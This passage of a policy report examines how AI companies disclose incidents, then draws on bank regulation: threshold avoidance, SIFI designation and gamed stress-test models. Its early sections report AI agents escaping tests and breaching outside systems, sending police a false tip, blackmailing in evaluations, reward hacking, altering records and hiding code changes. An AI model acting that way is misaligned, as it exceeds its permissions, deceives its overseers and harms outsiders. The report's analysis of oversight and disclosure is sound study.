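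Australian officials were slow too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, which OpenAI had sent to an inbox for tips from the public. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency had much less reason than OpenAI to fear AI regulation, so delays in sharing bad news can evidently happen without that fear.

In the other incident, on July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police complained about how long Anthropic took both to detect the tip and to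 report it, but only a delay after Anthropic had found the tip would count as withholding.

AI companies can miss an incident for months without trying to hide anything, because their staff read very little of what their agents do. According to Anthropic figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, the company's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

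A deadline like California's would not have fixed the delay in telling Services Australia. If SB 53 had covered the breach and the 15 days had started on August 12, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 27, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law doesn't require a company to tell the organisation whose system its model entered.

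### Regulation or bad publicity?

Both incidents affected public bodies, so a company that feared regulation had a reason to delay telling them. The fear would have been justified in Australia, where the government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The breach also strengthened the government's case for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027. But this doesn't show that OpenAI delayed because it feared regulation.

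A company that feared bad publicity would have had a similar reason to delay, and bad publicity can lead to regulation. In September, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The people Gladstone interviewed also described public opinion and government responses as one worry.

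Whether a company tells officials or the public first might help to separate the two motives. A company mainly worried about the press would tell officials in confidence and the public late or never, while one mainly worried about regulation would tell officials last. By the time Anthropic described its models' unintended actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It didn't publicly name the affected organisations, because they had asked it not to and it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This fits a concern for security much better than an attempt to hide from regulators.

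A more informative comparison would be how quickly AI companies notify private firms and government agencies after similar incidents, but nobody seems to have collected the dates. If companies consistently notified agencies later, fear of regulation would be a plausible reason.

Competition doesn't explain these delays very well. It gives a company a good reason to keep a new training method secret, but a rival can't copy anything from the news that an agent sent a false tip. Such news might still drive customers to a rival, but that is a worry about reputation.

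### A weakness that took a model offline

The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 gave companies a more concrete reason to be careful about what they tell the government. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a restricted version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Sherwood News cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order followed discussions between officials and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon's researchers said they had found ways around some of Fable 5's security restrictions. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the same technique could affect other companies' models.

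A developer that finds a similar weakness in its own model might now prefer to fix it quietly, though there is no evidence that any company has done so. Secrecy would not have protected Anthropic in this case, because researchers at another company had found the problem.

In the previous section's invented example, disclosing a flaw costs a company 30. If there is a 60% chance that someone else will reveal the flaw, keeping quiet costs 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, or 12 less than disclosure. But if getting caught hiding the flaw costs another 20, perhaps because regulators and customers stop trusting the company, the average cost of keeping quiet rises to 0.6 × 50 = 30, and the company no longer gains by it. Outside testing can therefore discourage withholding even if the regulator never learns what the company knew.

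### Embarrassing findings that companies published

Anthropic has repeatedly published findings that made its models look bad. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included the company's first detailed alignment assessment, which led to its research on blackmail. Anthropic published the card before SB 53 became law, so the law can't have required it.

The press coverage was predictably alarming. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail or other misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios, and described a test in which the model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. When Anthropic later published a paper about an experimental model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, IBTimes UK covered it in *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, under a headline about an AI "hiding dangerous intent 70% of the time".

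Anthropic kept publishing after the coverage. In a 2026 follow-up, it described models altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting for them. It explained that concrete examples help developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

Anthropic's behaviour is not good evidence of how the whole industry behaves. The company has built its reputation on safety, so it may gain more than its rivals from publishing bad news about its own models. Its blackmail research also found similar behaviour in other companies' models, which embarrassed its competitors too. Scientists at Google DeepMind said their company had held back research on rivals' weaknesses.

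OpenAI has also published embarrassing cases. By October 16, 2026, it had described 19 in which its agents had misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to a Fortune report that month. The number is weak evidence of how much OpenAI withholds, because outsiders don't know how many cases it found.

The searches behind these disclosures may be better evidence of openness than the number of cases. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet during tests, and said it had notified everyone affected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. OpenAI's review of old runs was even larger. A company trying mainly to avoid learning about reportable problems would not have searched so widely, although both companies did so only after some incidents had become known.

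### Did the new laws prompt these disclosures?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's incident clauses apply only if harm occurs. Pho also reported that State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, thought its narrower scope was a mistake.

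The disclosures seem to have prompted one another. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. On July 30 Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic published more findings in September and October. It said the October report was part of an effort to publish more often about its models' behaviour, because it considers transparency important.

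Public anger about late disclosure may also have led to faster reporting. Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police 13 days after Kobie reported Albanese's criticism of OpenAI. The timing could be a coincidence, since Anthropic was already reviewing its models' behaviour.

The laws could still have had an indirect influence, though outsiders can't observe it. A company that has already gathered information for its confidential reports to California on internal use can publish some of it with little extra work. SB 53 also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that knew its agents had broken into other organisations' systems would be taking a legal risk if it kept telling the public that the agents were under control.

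In several cases, governments acted after companies disclosed safety findings. Anthropic's October report prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). If companies conclude that disclosing findings brings new rules, they may publish less. Anthropic, at least, still published its October report three weeks after Newsom's order.

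In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that hid its findings mainly to avoid regulation would be unlikely to make that request. But OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure. It may have expected a tougher law anyway and wanted to help shape it.

California's first annual digest of incident reports, due in January 2027, may provide better evidence. Even without naming companies, it could show that they reported incidents to the state in 2026 that they never made public. It can't include incidents that a company told nobody about.

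## What did designation as systemically important do to banks and insurers?

American regulators have had the power to single out large financial firms for stricter supervision since 2010, and economists have studied how firms responded. Some banks kept their assets just below a legal threshold, and some of the world's largest banks shrank on the day regulators measured them. Regulators also designated four non-bank companies by name. One restructured, one won in court, and regulators later released the other two from designation. The economists' studies measured size and trading, not how much firms studied their own risks, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment research.

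### Thresholds for banks, votes for everyone else

Some of the firms whose troubles caused the 2008 financial crisis were not ordinary banks, including the insurer AIG, which the government had to rescue. The Congressional Research Service's *“Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that state regulators oversee insurers but don't supervise an insurer's whole corporate group, which may operate across states and in other businesses. Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which put the Federal Reserve in charge of stricter rules for the largest financial firms. These rules include holding more capital to absorb losses and writing "living wills" that explain how to wind the firm down.

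Banks originally came under these rules automatically if they had at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules should apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

The Act set no such threshold for non-banks. Instead, it created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee made up mostly of financial regulators and chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. To do so, two-thirds of its voting members, including the Secretary, must agree that severe financial distress at the company, or the size, concentration or connections to other firms of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. A company designated in this way is called a systemically important financial institution, or SIFI.

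A size threshold is easy to apply and predict, but size is only a rough guide to danger. A vote lets regulators consider how a particular firm could do damage, but they have to justify every case, and the firm can challenge the decision. The state AI laws work like the bank threshold, with no vote on whether a particular developer is dangerous.

### AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife

The Council has designated only four companies as SIFIs, and none has kept the label.

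| Company | Designation | Release | Time as a SIFI | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | 4 years 2 months | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Just under 3 years | Restructuring, then Council vote |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | 5 years 1 month | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | 1 year 3 months | Court ruling |

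GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, restructured after it was designated. If the restructuring made the company less dangerous, GE Capital is the best example of designation working as intended. But General Electric could have had commercial reasons to change its lending business anyway, so the order of events doesn't prove that designation caused the restructuring.

MetLife sued instead, and a federal district court threw out its designation. The Council appealed, then dropped the appeal after a change of administration, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Proposes Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026). The law firm also links the ruling to two demands that have been part of the debate since: that the Council weigh the costs of a designation against its benefits, and that it assess how likely the company is to get into financial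 trouble.

AIG and Prudential kept the label longest and lost it during President Trump's first term. The Congressional Research Service attributes the four exits to a mix of business changes, court decisions and the changing philosophy of the Council's leaders. A company that disliked its designation could therefore try waiting for new leaders who might remove it.

The four cases are a poor test of strict supervision, because the Federal Reserve never finalised its stricter requirements for designated non-banks. Critics had argued that rules written for banks didn't suit insurers and other businesses. MetLife challenged its designation before anyone knew what the full consequences would be.

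### The 2026 proposal to examine activities first

On March 25, 2026, the Council voted unanimously to propose new guidance that would make designation a last resort. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2026), the Council would first look for risky products and practices across the financial system and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that failed.

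Even then, the expected benefits would have to justify the expected costs, which could include harm to the company's ability to innovate. The Council would also have to assess how likely the company was to fall into severe distress. The potential damage to the economy would have to be "severe", whereas under the Council's 2023 framework it is enough that events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity.

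The proposal would also give companies a chance to avoid designation. After a preliminary review, the Council would tell the company or its regulators how they could address the threat, and would expect them to do so within 180 days. A company in GE Capital's position could then restructure without ever becoming a SIFI.

Most of the proposal returns to 2019 guidance that the Council abandoned in 2023. The Congressional Research Service found that regulators rarely wrote new rules for risky activities after prioritizing them in 2019. If that happened again, the Council would neither designate companies nor regulate what they do. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other advocacy groups, opposes the proposal because it would make dangerous firms harder to designate.

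The proposal doesn't appear to be final yet. Public comments closed on May 14, and the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the Council's July meeting describes the guidance as still in progress. An account of the September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory Reform* (2026), mentions no vote on it. The change might have little practical effect because, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, the Council has designated no company for more than a decade.

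Ball and Ramakrishnan cite finance as a precedent for regulating AI companies as companies, but the precedent is mixed. The automatic thresholds for banks have survived, though Congress raised them, while regulators have not used their power to designate individual non-banks since 2014. The repeated reversals could also discourage research, because a company that expects to lose its designation within a few years has little reason to start a ten-year research programme to satisfy its supervisor.

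### Banks that stayed small

Banks report their assets every quarter, so economists can see when they avoid a threshold. In *Watch what they do, not what they say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) used about 40,000 quarterly observations of American banks between 2001 and 2019. After Dodd-Frank, unusually many banks had assets just below $10 billion and just below $50 billion, the sizes at which new rules began to apply. There were no such clusters at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain the pattern. The clusters at the two thresholds were also absent before the Act, and they shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

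The size of a cluster reveals how much the rules cost. Suppose a bank would be most profitable with assets a little above $10 billion. It can grow to that size and bear the cost of the rules, or it can stay at $10 billion and give up some profit. At one particular size the two options are equally good, and in the model of Alvero and colleagues the cost of the rules, as a share of profits, is then

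τ = 1 − (1 + d)e^(−d),

where d is the natural logarithm of the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. They estimated that banks with a preferred size of up to about $11 billion stayed below $10 billion. This makes d = ln(1.1) ≈ 0.095 and τ about 0.43%, close to their more exact estimate of 0.41% of annual profits.

For small values of d, the cost is roughly d²/2, so a bank can stay almost a tenth below its preferred size and lose less than half a percent of its profits. But a bank that would prefer to have $20 billion in assets would lose about 15% of its profits by staying at $10 billion, so it grows and accepts the rules. Even rules that cost little to follow can therefore cause avoidance, but only among firms close to the threshold.

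The extra rules that apply at $50 billion in assets cost banks another 0.11% of profits. For a bank of that size, the Dodd-Frank rules cost about $4.16 million a year in total, equal to the pay of 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher, and Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflated them to win lighter rules. Legislators should probably treat AI companies' estimates of their compliance costs with similar caution.

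The study can't show which rule the banks were avoiding, because at $10 billion a bank faced a cap on debit card fees, a new consumer regulator, a requirement for a risk committee and annual stress tests. The New York Fed's research blog found the same clustering and notes that banks also had to publish their stress test results (Liberty Street Economics, 2016). Some banks may have stayed small partly to avoid running tests whose results they had to publish, which would be the closest parallel to an AI company avoiding safety research. But the fee cap alone might explain the clustering just as well.

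### Banks that shrank at the end of the year

The largest international banks face another kind of designation. Regulators score each bank's systemic importance using indicators such as the face value of its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). A bank with a high enough score becomes a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, and must hold extra capital. Most indicators are measured on a single date, usually at the end of the year, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking in December and growing again in January, which economists call window dressing.

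*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam) followed large international banks over eight years. At year-end, the G-SIBs cut their exposures about twice as much as other banks did, and they also increased them more afterwards. The effect was especially clear among G-SIBs close to a boundary between two capital requirements, and among those that already had a high requirement. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found larger reductions at banks with more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

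Banks have other reasons to adjust their books in December, so the pattern alone doesn't show how much the scores matter. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) tries to isolate their effect, and attributes about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives to the G-SIB rules, equivalent to 3% to 5% of global activity a year. Difference in differences works better here than for AI companies, because there are many more banks to compare and their regulators hold detailed data on them.

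The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disagrees. It found no clear case for systematic window dressing by its members in American data from 2018 to 2023. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it could be right about American banks even if the global estimate is sound. In a review, the ECB (2023) called the evidence of window dressing solid.

Window dressing can also affect other banks' scores, because the method scores banks relative to one another. Suppose two banks each hold 5% of the world's derivatives. If the first cuts its holdings by a fifth and nothing else changes, its share falls to 4.04%. The second bank's share rises to 5.05%, which makes it look slightly more important.

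Regulators have considered calculating the indicators from daily figures, which would make a brief reduction in December almost useless. A safety evaluation just before a model's release has the same weakness as a year-end measurement. A company can assign its best evaluators to the model for those weeks, then move them to other work while customers use the model and engineers change it.

### Could AI companies restructure in the same way?

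The rules for banks and for AI companies both concentrate supervision on firms whose failures could harm outsiders, and both define those firms partly by numerical thresholds. AI companies could try to stay below the thresholds, but this would probably help only a few of them.

The state laws apply in full to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. If full coverage costs a company the same share of its profits as the $10 billion threshold cost banks, then under the bank formula, only companies that would otherwise have revenue between $500 million and about $549 million would stay below the cutoff. This estimate is rough because the formula depends on how banks raise money. But a company whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in about seven weeks, and the best-known developers are already far above it.

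A company could delay the full duties more easily than it could avoid them permanently. The threshold applies to revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a company just over it could put off the duties for a year by moving a large contract from December to January. It would have to move real revenue, though, because the test covers the whole year's income, not what the company holds on one day.

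A company could also change its legal form to avoid regulation. Two American banks that failed in 2023, Signature and First Republic, were outside the stricter Dodd-Frank rules because they had no holding company, although their business resembled that of similarly sized banks with one. The Congressional Research Service doesn't suggest that they chose this structure to avoid the rules. The state AI laws partly close this gap by counting affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't escape by moving its models into a subsidiary. It would have to transfer them to a company with different owners, which is a lot to give up to avoid a safety framework and some reports.

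The computing threshold is probably easier to avoid. A developer could stop a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American limit, and the model might be only slightly weaker. Outsiders would struggle to notice. Alvero and colleagues had thousands of bank reports, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, and they rarely publish exact training figures. An outside estimate that was off by 20% could put such a model on the wrong side of the limit.

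A developer could also follow GE Capital and leave the business that brought it under the rules, for instance by ending its own frontier training and licensing another company's model. Regulators partly want banks to shrink, since the extra capital requirement is meant to encourage large banks to become less systemically important. A developer that stopped frontier training would pose less danger itself, but its alignment research would suffer because its researchers would lose direct access to the training of the newest models.

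The main worry for alignment research, more than any of these manoeuvres, is that a company can stay well above every threshold, file all its reports and still move people from difficult research to routine tests. That shift may leave no public record. Economists could measure how banks responded to designation, including by shrinking, because the rules and the responses both involved quantities that banks already reported. The nearest equivalents for AI companies would be the number of safety staff and the amount of computing used for safety work, and most AI companies publish neither.

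### Does the label help the company?

Designation might also benefit a company. If lenders believe the government will rescue a firm, they will lend to it more cheaply, and the firm may take bigger risks. One of the Council's legal purposes is to end that belief, but the Congressional Research Service warns that markets could treat the list of strictly regulated firms as a list of those the government would save. The Council's 2026 proposal assumes designation could have the opposite effect, since it would count a firm's loss of any implicit "too big to fail" subsidy as a benefit to the economy. Neither document measures the effect.

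The firms' behaviour suggests that the label was a net burden for at least some of them. MetLife went to court to remove it, and banks gave up profits to stay below the thresholds. The estimates by Alvero and colleagues are also net of any private benefit from complying. But banks with $10 billion or $50 billion in assets are much smaller than the ones a government would be most likely to rescue, so the study can't rule out an advantage for the largest banks.

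Large banks may have gained in a less direct way. In a simulation by Alvero and colleagues, banks with more than $50 billion in assets increased their market share under Dodd-Frank, even though they faced the strictest rules. Medium-sized banks limited their growth to stay below the thresholds, and fewer small banks entered the market because they could expect to earn less if they grew. The simulation doesn't include any effect of the rules on how much risk banks take.

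The AI laws don't promise to rescue any company, so any advantage would have to come from elsewhere. New York will publish a list of registered developers, and a cautious customer such as a hospital might treat being listed as a sign of quality, although it shows only that a company is large and has filed its paperwork. Seeing the secret federal review framework early may also give the big companies an advantage.

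If designation does become a selling point, companies will have less reason to avoid it and more reason to publish safety research that reassures customers. That would favour research that reports good news over research on unsolved problems.

Critics of the Council's first guidance, from 2012, made the opposite complaint, that a designated company bore costs its undesignated competitors did not, even when they sold the same products. While MetLife was designated, AIG and Prudential were too, but other life insurers were not. An AI developer just above the revenue threshold could make the same objection about one just below it, though the leading developers mostly compete with one another under the same rules.

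### Proposals to designate technology companies

The Council can't designate an AI developer, because its power covers only financial companies. It has an AI working group, but the Treasury describes that group's work as supporting the resilience of the financial system.

*Systemically Important Technology*, an article in the Texas Law Review, proposes a separate regulatory system for technology. Regulators would identify "systemically important network institutions" using criteria from finance, such as size, connections to other firms and how easily customers could find a substitute. Those companies would face closer scrutiny. A Technology Stability Oversight Council, or TechSOC, would bring federal regulators together to look for risks that spread from one company to others.

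The article's best argument for judging companies individually is that a fairly small firm can become essential. Zoom was far smaller than Google or Amazon, with about 4,400 employees and $2.65 billion in revenue at the start of 2021, but many businesses, universities and schools could hardly have functioned without it during the pandemic. A simple size threshold high enough to exempt most of the industry might have missed it. The article also argues that concern about systemic risk could attract support from both parties, whereas disputes about speech, privacy and monopoly have stalled.

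This proposal is mainly about what happens when an important service stops working, whereas the frontier AI laws are about what a working model might do. The companies that matter most for one concern can differ from those that matter most for the other. A developer whose model customers could easily replace with a competitor's would seem unimportant under the substitutes test, even if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A cloud provider that trains no models could seem extremely important. TechSOC would therefore need different criteria if its purpose included misaligned AI.

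The article also credits financial regulation with passing a stern test during the pandemic. The Council had released its last non-bank SIFI in 2018, before the pandemic, so this success is not good evidence for designating companies one by one. A technology council with the same powers could expect challenges like MetLife's, and it would have to show a court why a particular company's failure would be so harmful. For an AI developer, much of the evidence would come from the company's own safety research, so a company that feared designation would have a reason not to do that research.

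## What did supervisory stress tests do to banks' own study of risk?

Large banks build their own risk models, so regulation's effect on those models is closer evidence about company research than its effect on the banks' size. When European regulators let banks' own risk estimates affect how much capital the banks needed, the estimates tended to be too low. The US Federal Reserve avoids part of this problem by using its own models in its stress tests. For years it kept those models partly secret, but in September 2026 it voted to open them to yearly public comment.

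### How the American test works

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets take the Federal Reserve's test every year, and most of those with $100 billion to $250 billion take it every other year, according to *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve's proposal to change the test.

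The Federal Reserve begins by writing a scenario for a severe recession. It chooses a path for unemployment, then matching paths for other economic measures. According to Particle.news' *Fed Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Scenarios, Freezes Capital Buffers Until 2027*, the 2026 test covered 32 banks and assumed that unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell about 30% and commercial property prices fell about 39%.

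The Federal Reserve then feeds the scenario and each bank's data into its own models, which use the same parameters for every bank. The models project the bank's losses, revenue and capital. Since 2020 the result has helped set the bank's "stress capital buffer", which the bank must hold on top of the ordinary minimum:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year's planned dividends.

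All three are percentages of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Suppose a bank with $1 trillion of these assets starts with capital of 12%, falls to 9.2% in the scenario and plans dividends of 0.6%. Its buffer is 3.4%, or $34 billion. A more lenient model that put the low point at 9.7% would reduce the buffer by $5 billion.

The largest banks must also run the scenario through their own models. Supervisors use the results mainly to judge how well a bank manages risk, so a bank can't reduce its buffer by making its own model more optimistic.

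### Why the models stayed partly secret

If a bank knew exactly how the Federal Reserve calculated losses, it could look for assets that were riskier than the formula implied. Those assets would earn more interest without increasing the bank's required capital buffer. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes a similar complaint about the first international capital rules, from 1988. Those rules put assets into a few broad categories, which gave banks a reason to pick the riskiest assets in each.

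Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, argued for keeping the models secret when the board proposed publishing them. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would game the test and that modelling would become less conservative. He warned that the test could become "an ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort".

Banks objected to having their capital requirements set by a calculation they couldn't check. Hintze (2026) reports that industry groups sued in December 2024, complaining that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. The Federal Reserve now argues that openness would help banks plan their capital and understand what a new line of business would cost them.

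In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling the freeze an example of the stagnation that public comment would cause, because buffers would no longer reflect banks' latest risks.

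The board approved the changes 6–1 on September 30 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). A Chinese news report, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, gives more detail. The public will comment each year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028, the buffer for banks tested every year will depend on the average of two years' results. The Federal Reserve expects its changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Barr, again the only dissenter, said the changes would significantly weaken the test.

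The new timetable limits one way banks could game the test. Under the proposal, which the final rules closely follow, the Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by October 15, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025). ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reports that the proposal also moved the date for measuring banks' assets to September 30, so the test would use the portfolio a bank held before it saw the draft. If the date had stayed at December 31, banks would have had eleven weeks to sell whatever the scenario hit hardest. Banks can still study the published models and adjust their portfolios for later years.

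### German banks that underestimated defaults

New international rules in 2007 let banks use their own models to set part of their capital requirements. A bank estimated the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and a higher estimate meant the bank had to hold more capital. Behn and colleagues studied 1,603 German banks. Only 45 large ones adopted this approach, but they made about half the loans.

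Supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, after a bank had used a model internally for at least three years. So for several years, the same bank's estimates affected the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others.

Behn and colleagues used this to compare banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two banks. Both estimate its chance of default, but only one needs more capital if its estimate is high. On average, banks whose capital requirement depended on their estimate reported a chance of default 22% to 29% lower than the other banks did, or 0.71% to 0.78% where the others reported 1%. This reduced the capital required for a loan to a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

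The estimates were also too low compared with what happened:

| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Average estimated chance of default | Actual default rate, lowest and highest year |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate affects capital | 1.8% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Estimate doesn't affect capital | 2.6% | 1.9% to 2.6% |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than they had to hold. The financial crisis can't easily explain the gap, because the same banks' other estimates were about right or slightly too high. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, 8.8% compared with 7.9%, which suggests they recognised the risk.

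The underestimates were largest where a bank had the most to gain, such as when it was short of capital. They were smaller for the few companies with an outside credit rating. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were more careful there because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the rating.

When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate didn't change significantly, so banks don't seem to have simply lowered the numbers they already had. The problem was worse among new loans. By 2010, estimates were too low by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. One possible explanation is that banks stopped collecting unfavourable information that is hard to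 verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. That would fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of measured and unmeasured work.

Even so, the approved models were better at ranking borrowers. A bank could correctly judge that one company was riskier than another while underestimating the risk of both. An AI evaluation could have the same flaw, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a test that ranks AI models correctly also measures how dangerous they are.

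Other researchers found similar patterns outside Germany. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) cites a study of large American corporate loans in which banks short of capital reported lower risk. It also cites a study of American, Canadian and European trading operations in which banks' risk reports became less informative after their capital fell.

### Models that fitted each year's test

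In the European Union's stress tests, banks run the scenario through their own models, and supervisors question the results before publication. The results influence how much capital the banks need. Niepmann and Stebunovs examined whether 50 banks changed their models between the 2014 and 2016 tests in ways that reduced their projected losses.

They couldn't see the models, so they reconstructed them from the published projections. For each type of loan, they estimated

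log(*l* / (1 − *l*)) = α + β*F*,

where *l* is the share of loans a bank projected it would lose, *F* combines a country's economic growth, unemployment and inflation in the scenario, and β measures how strongly the bank's losses respond to *F*. The term α captures differences between banks that the scenario doesn't explain. They could then put the 2016 scenario through the 2014 models, and the other way round.

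| Projected losses in the crisis scenario | 2014 models | 2016 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 scenario and loans | €254 billion | €387 billion |
| 2016 scenario and loans | €237 billion | €179 billion |

Each year's models produced the lower total loss on that year's test. The 2016 models were lenient on the crisis that regulators described in 2016, but not in general, since they would have produced much larger losses on the 2014 test.

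Some banks had moved to safer or riskier loans, which should change their models. After allowing for this, Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated that the model changes reduced banks' projected losses by an amount equal to 1.7% of their core capital on average, and 15% for the ten banks that benefited most. The banks that the new scenario would have hurt most made the changes that reduced their projected losses most. Banks also made larger changes for countries that accounted for more of their lending.

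Investors apparently didn't believe the loans had become safer. When a bank's model changes cut its projected losses by 10%, its share price rose by about 0.2 percentage points more than overall market movements would predict. The cost of insuring its debt also tended to rise, though this result is statistically weaker. Both results are consistent with investors expecting the bank to be allowed to hold less capital, which is good for shareholders and bad for lenders.

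These results don't prove that banks manipulated their models, because supervisors may have requested some of the changes and the reconstructed models are approximations. The models also didn't get worse at predicting ordinary losses, so a regulator who checked only overall accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The 2014 versions explained 48% of the variation in banks' actual loss rates from 2013 to 2016, and the 2016 versions explained 50%.

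Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that the American method, in which the regulator runs the models, leaves less room for such adjustments. They work for the Federal Reserve, which runs those models, but their argument is plausible because a bank that can't change the model can change its results only by changing its assets.

### Did everyone start using the same model?

A bank whose capital requirement depends on the Federal Reserve's model has a reason to learn to predict that model's results, even if it thinks another model would measure risk better. If every bank did this, they could all miss the same danger.

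Suppose each of 30 banks has a 10% chance of overlooking a particular risk. If the banks do their research independently, an average of three will overlook it, and the chance that ten or more do is about 1 in 2,200. If all 30 copy one model with the same 10% chance of error, the average is still three, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that every bank will overlook the risk.

The evidence that banks' own models have converged is weak. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a study by Glasserman and Tangirala, who found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 American tests were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took both. Gallardo and colleagues found that results had stabilised enough for banks to estimate them more precisely, and that the more sophisticated banks then held less capital above the minimum. Both studies are about how predictable the Federal Reserve's results were. Banks could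 learn to predict those results and still use a different model for their own decisions.

However, Covas, also cited by Niepmann and Stebunovs, found that banks' own projections still differed from the Federal Reserve's and that the differences were only partly predictable. In Europe, the accuracy of banks' models became more similar between 2014 and 2016, but models can be similarly accurate and still make different mistakes.

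Even if banks keep different models, the American test makes their buffers depend on the Federal Reserve's model. If that model omits a risk, every bank exposed to that risk gets a buffer that is too small. Publishing the model could worsen the problem by encouraging banks to copy it, or reduce the problem by letting outsiders find the mistake. The new rules are too recent for anyone to know which effect will be larger.

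### What the tests improved

The strongest evidence in favour of stress tests is the growth in banks' capital. Since 2009, the banks that take the American test have added over $1 trillion in capital and more than doubled their ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets. The tests deserve only part of the credit, because regulators also introduced several other capital rules after the 2008 crisis, and the Federal Reserve attributes the growth to both.

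The Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that no bank in the three strictest of the Federal Reserve's four categories had got into serious trouble since the stricter rules began. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was in the least strict category. That record is encouraging, but it covers few banks and doesn't isolate the effect of testing.

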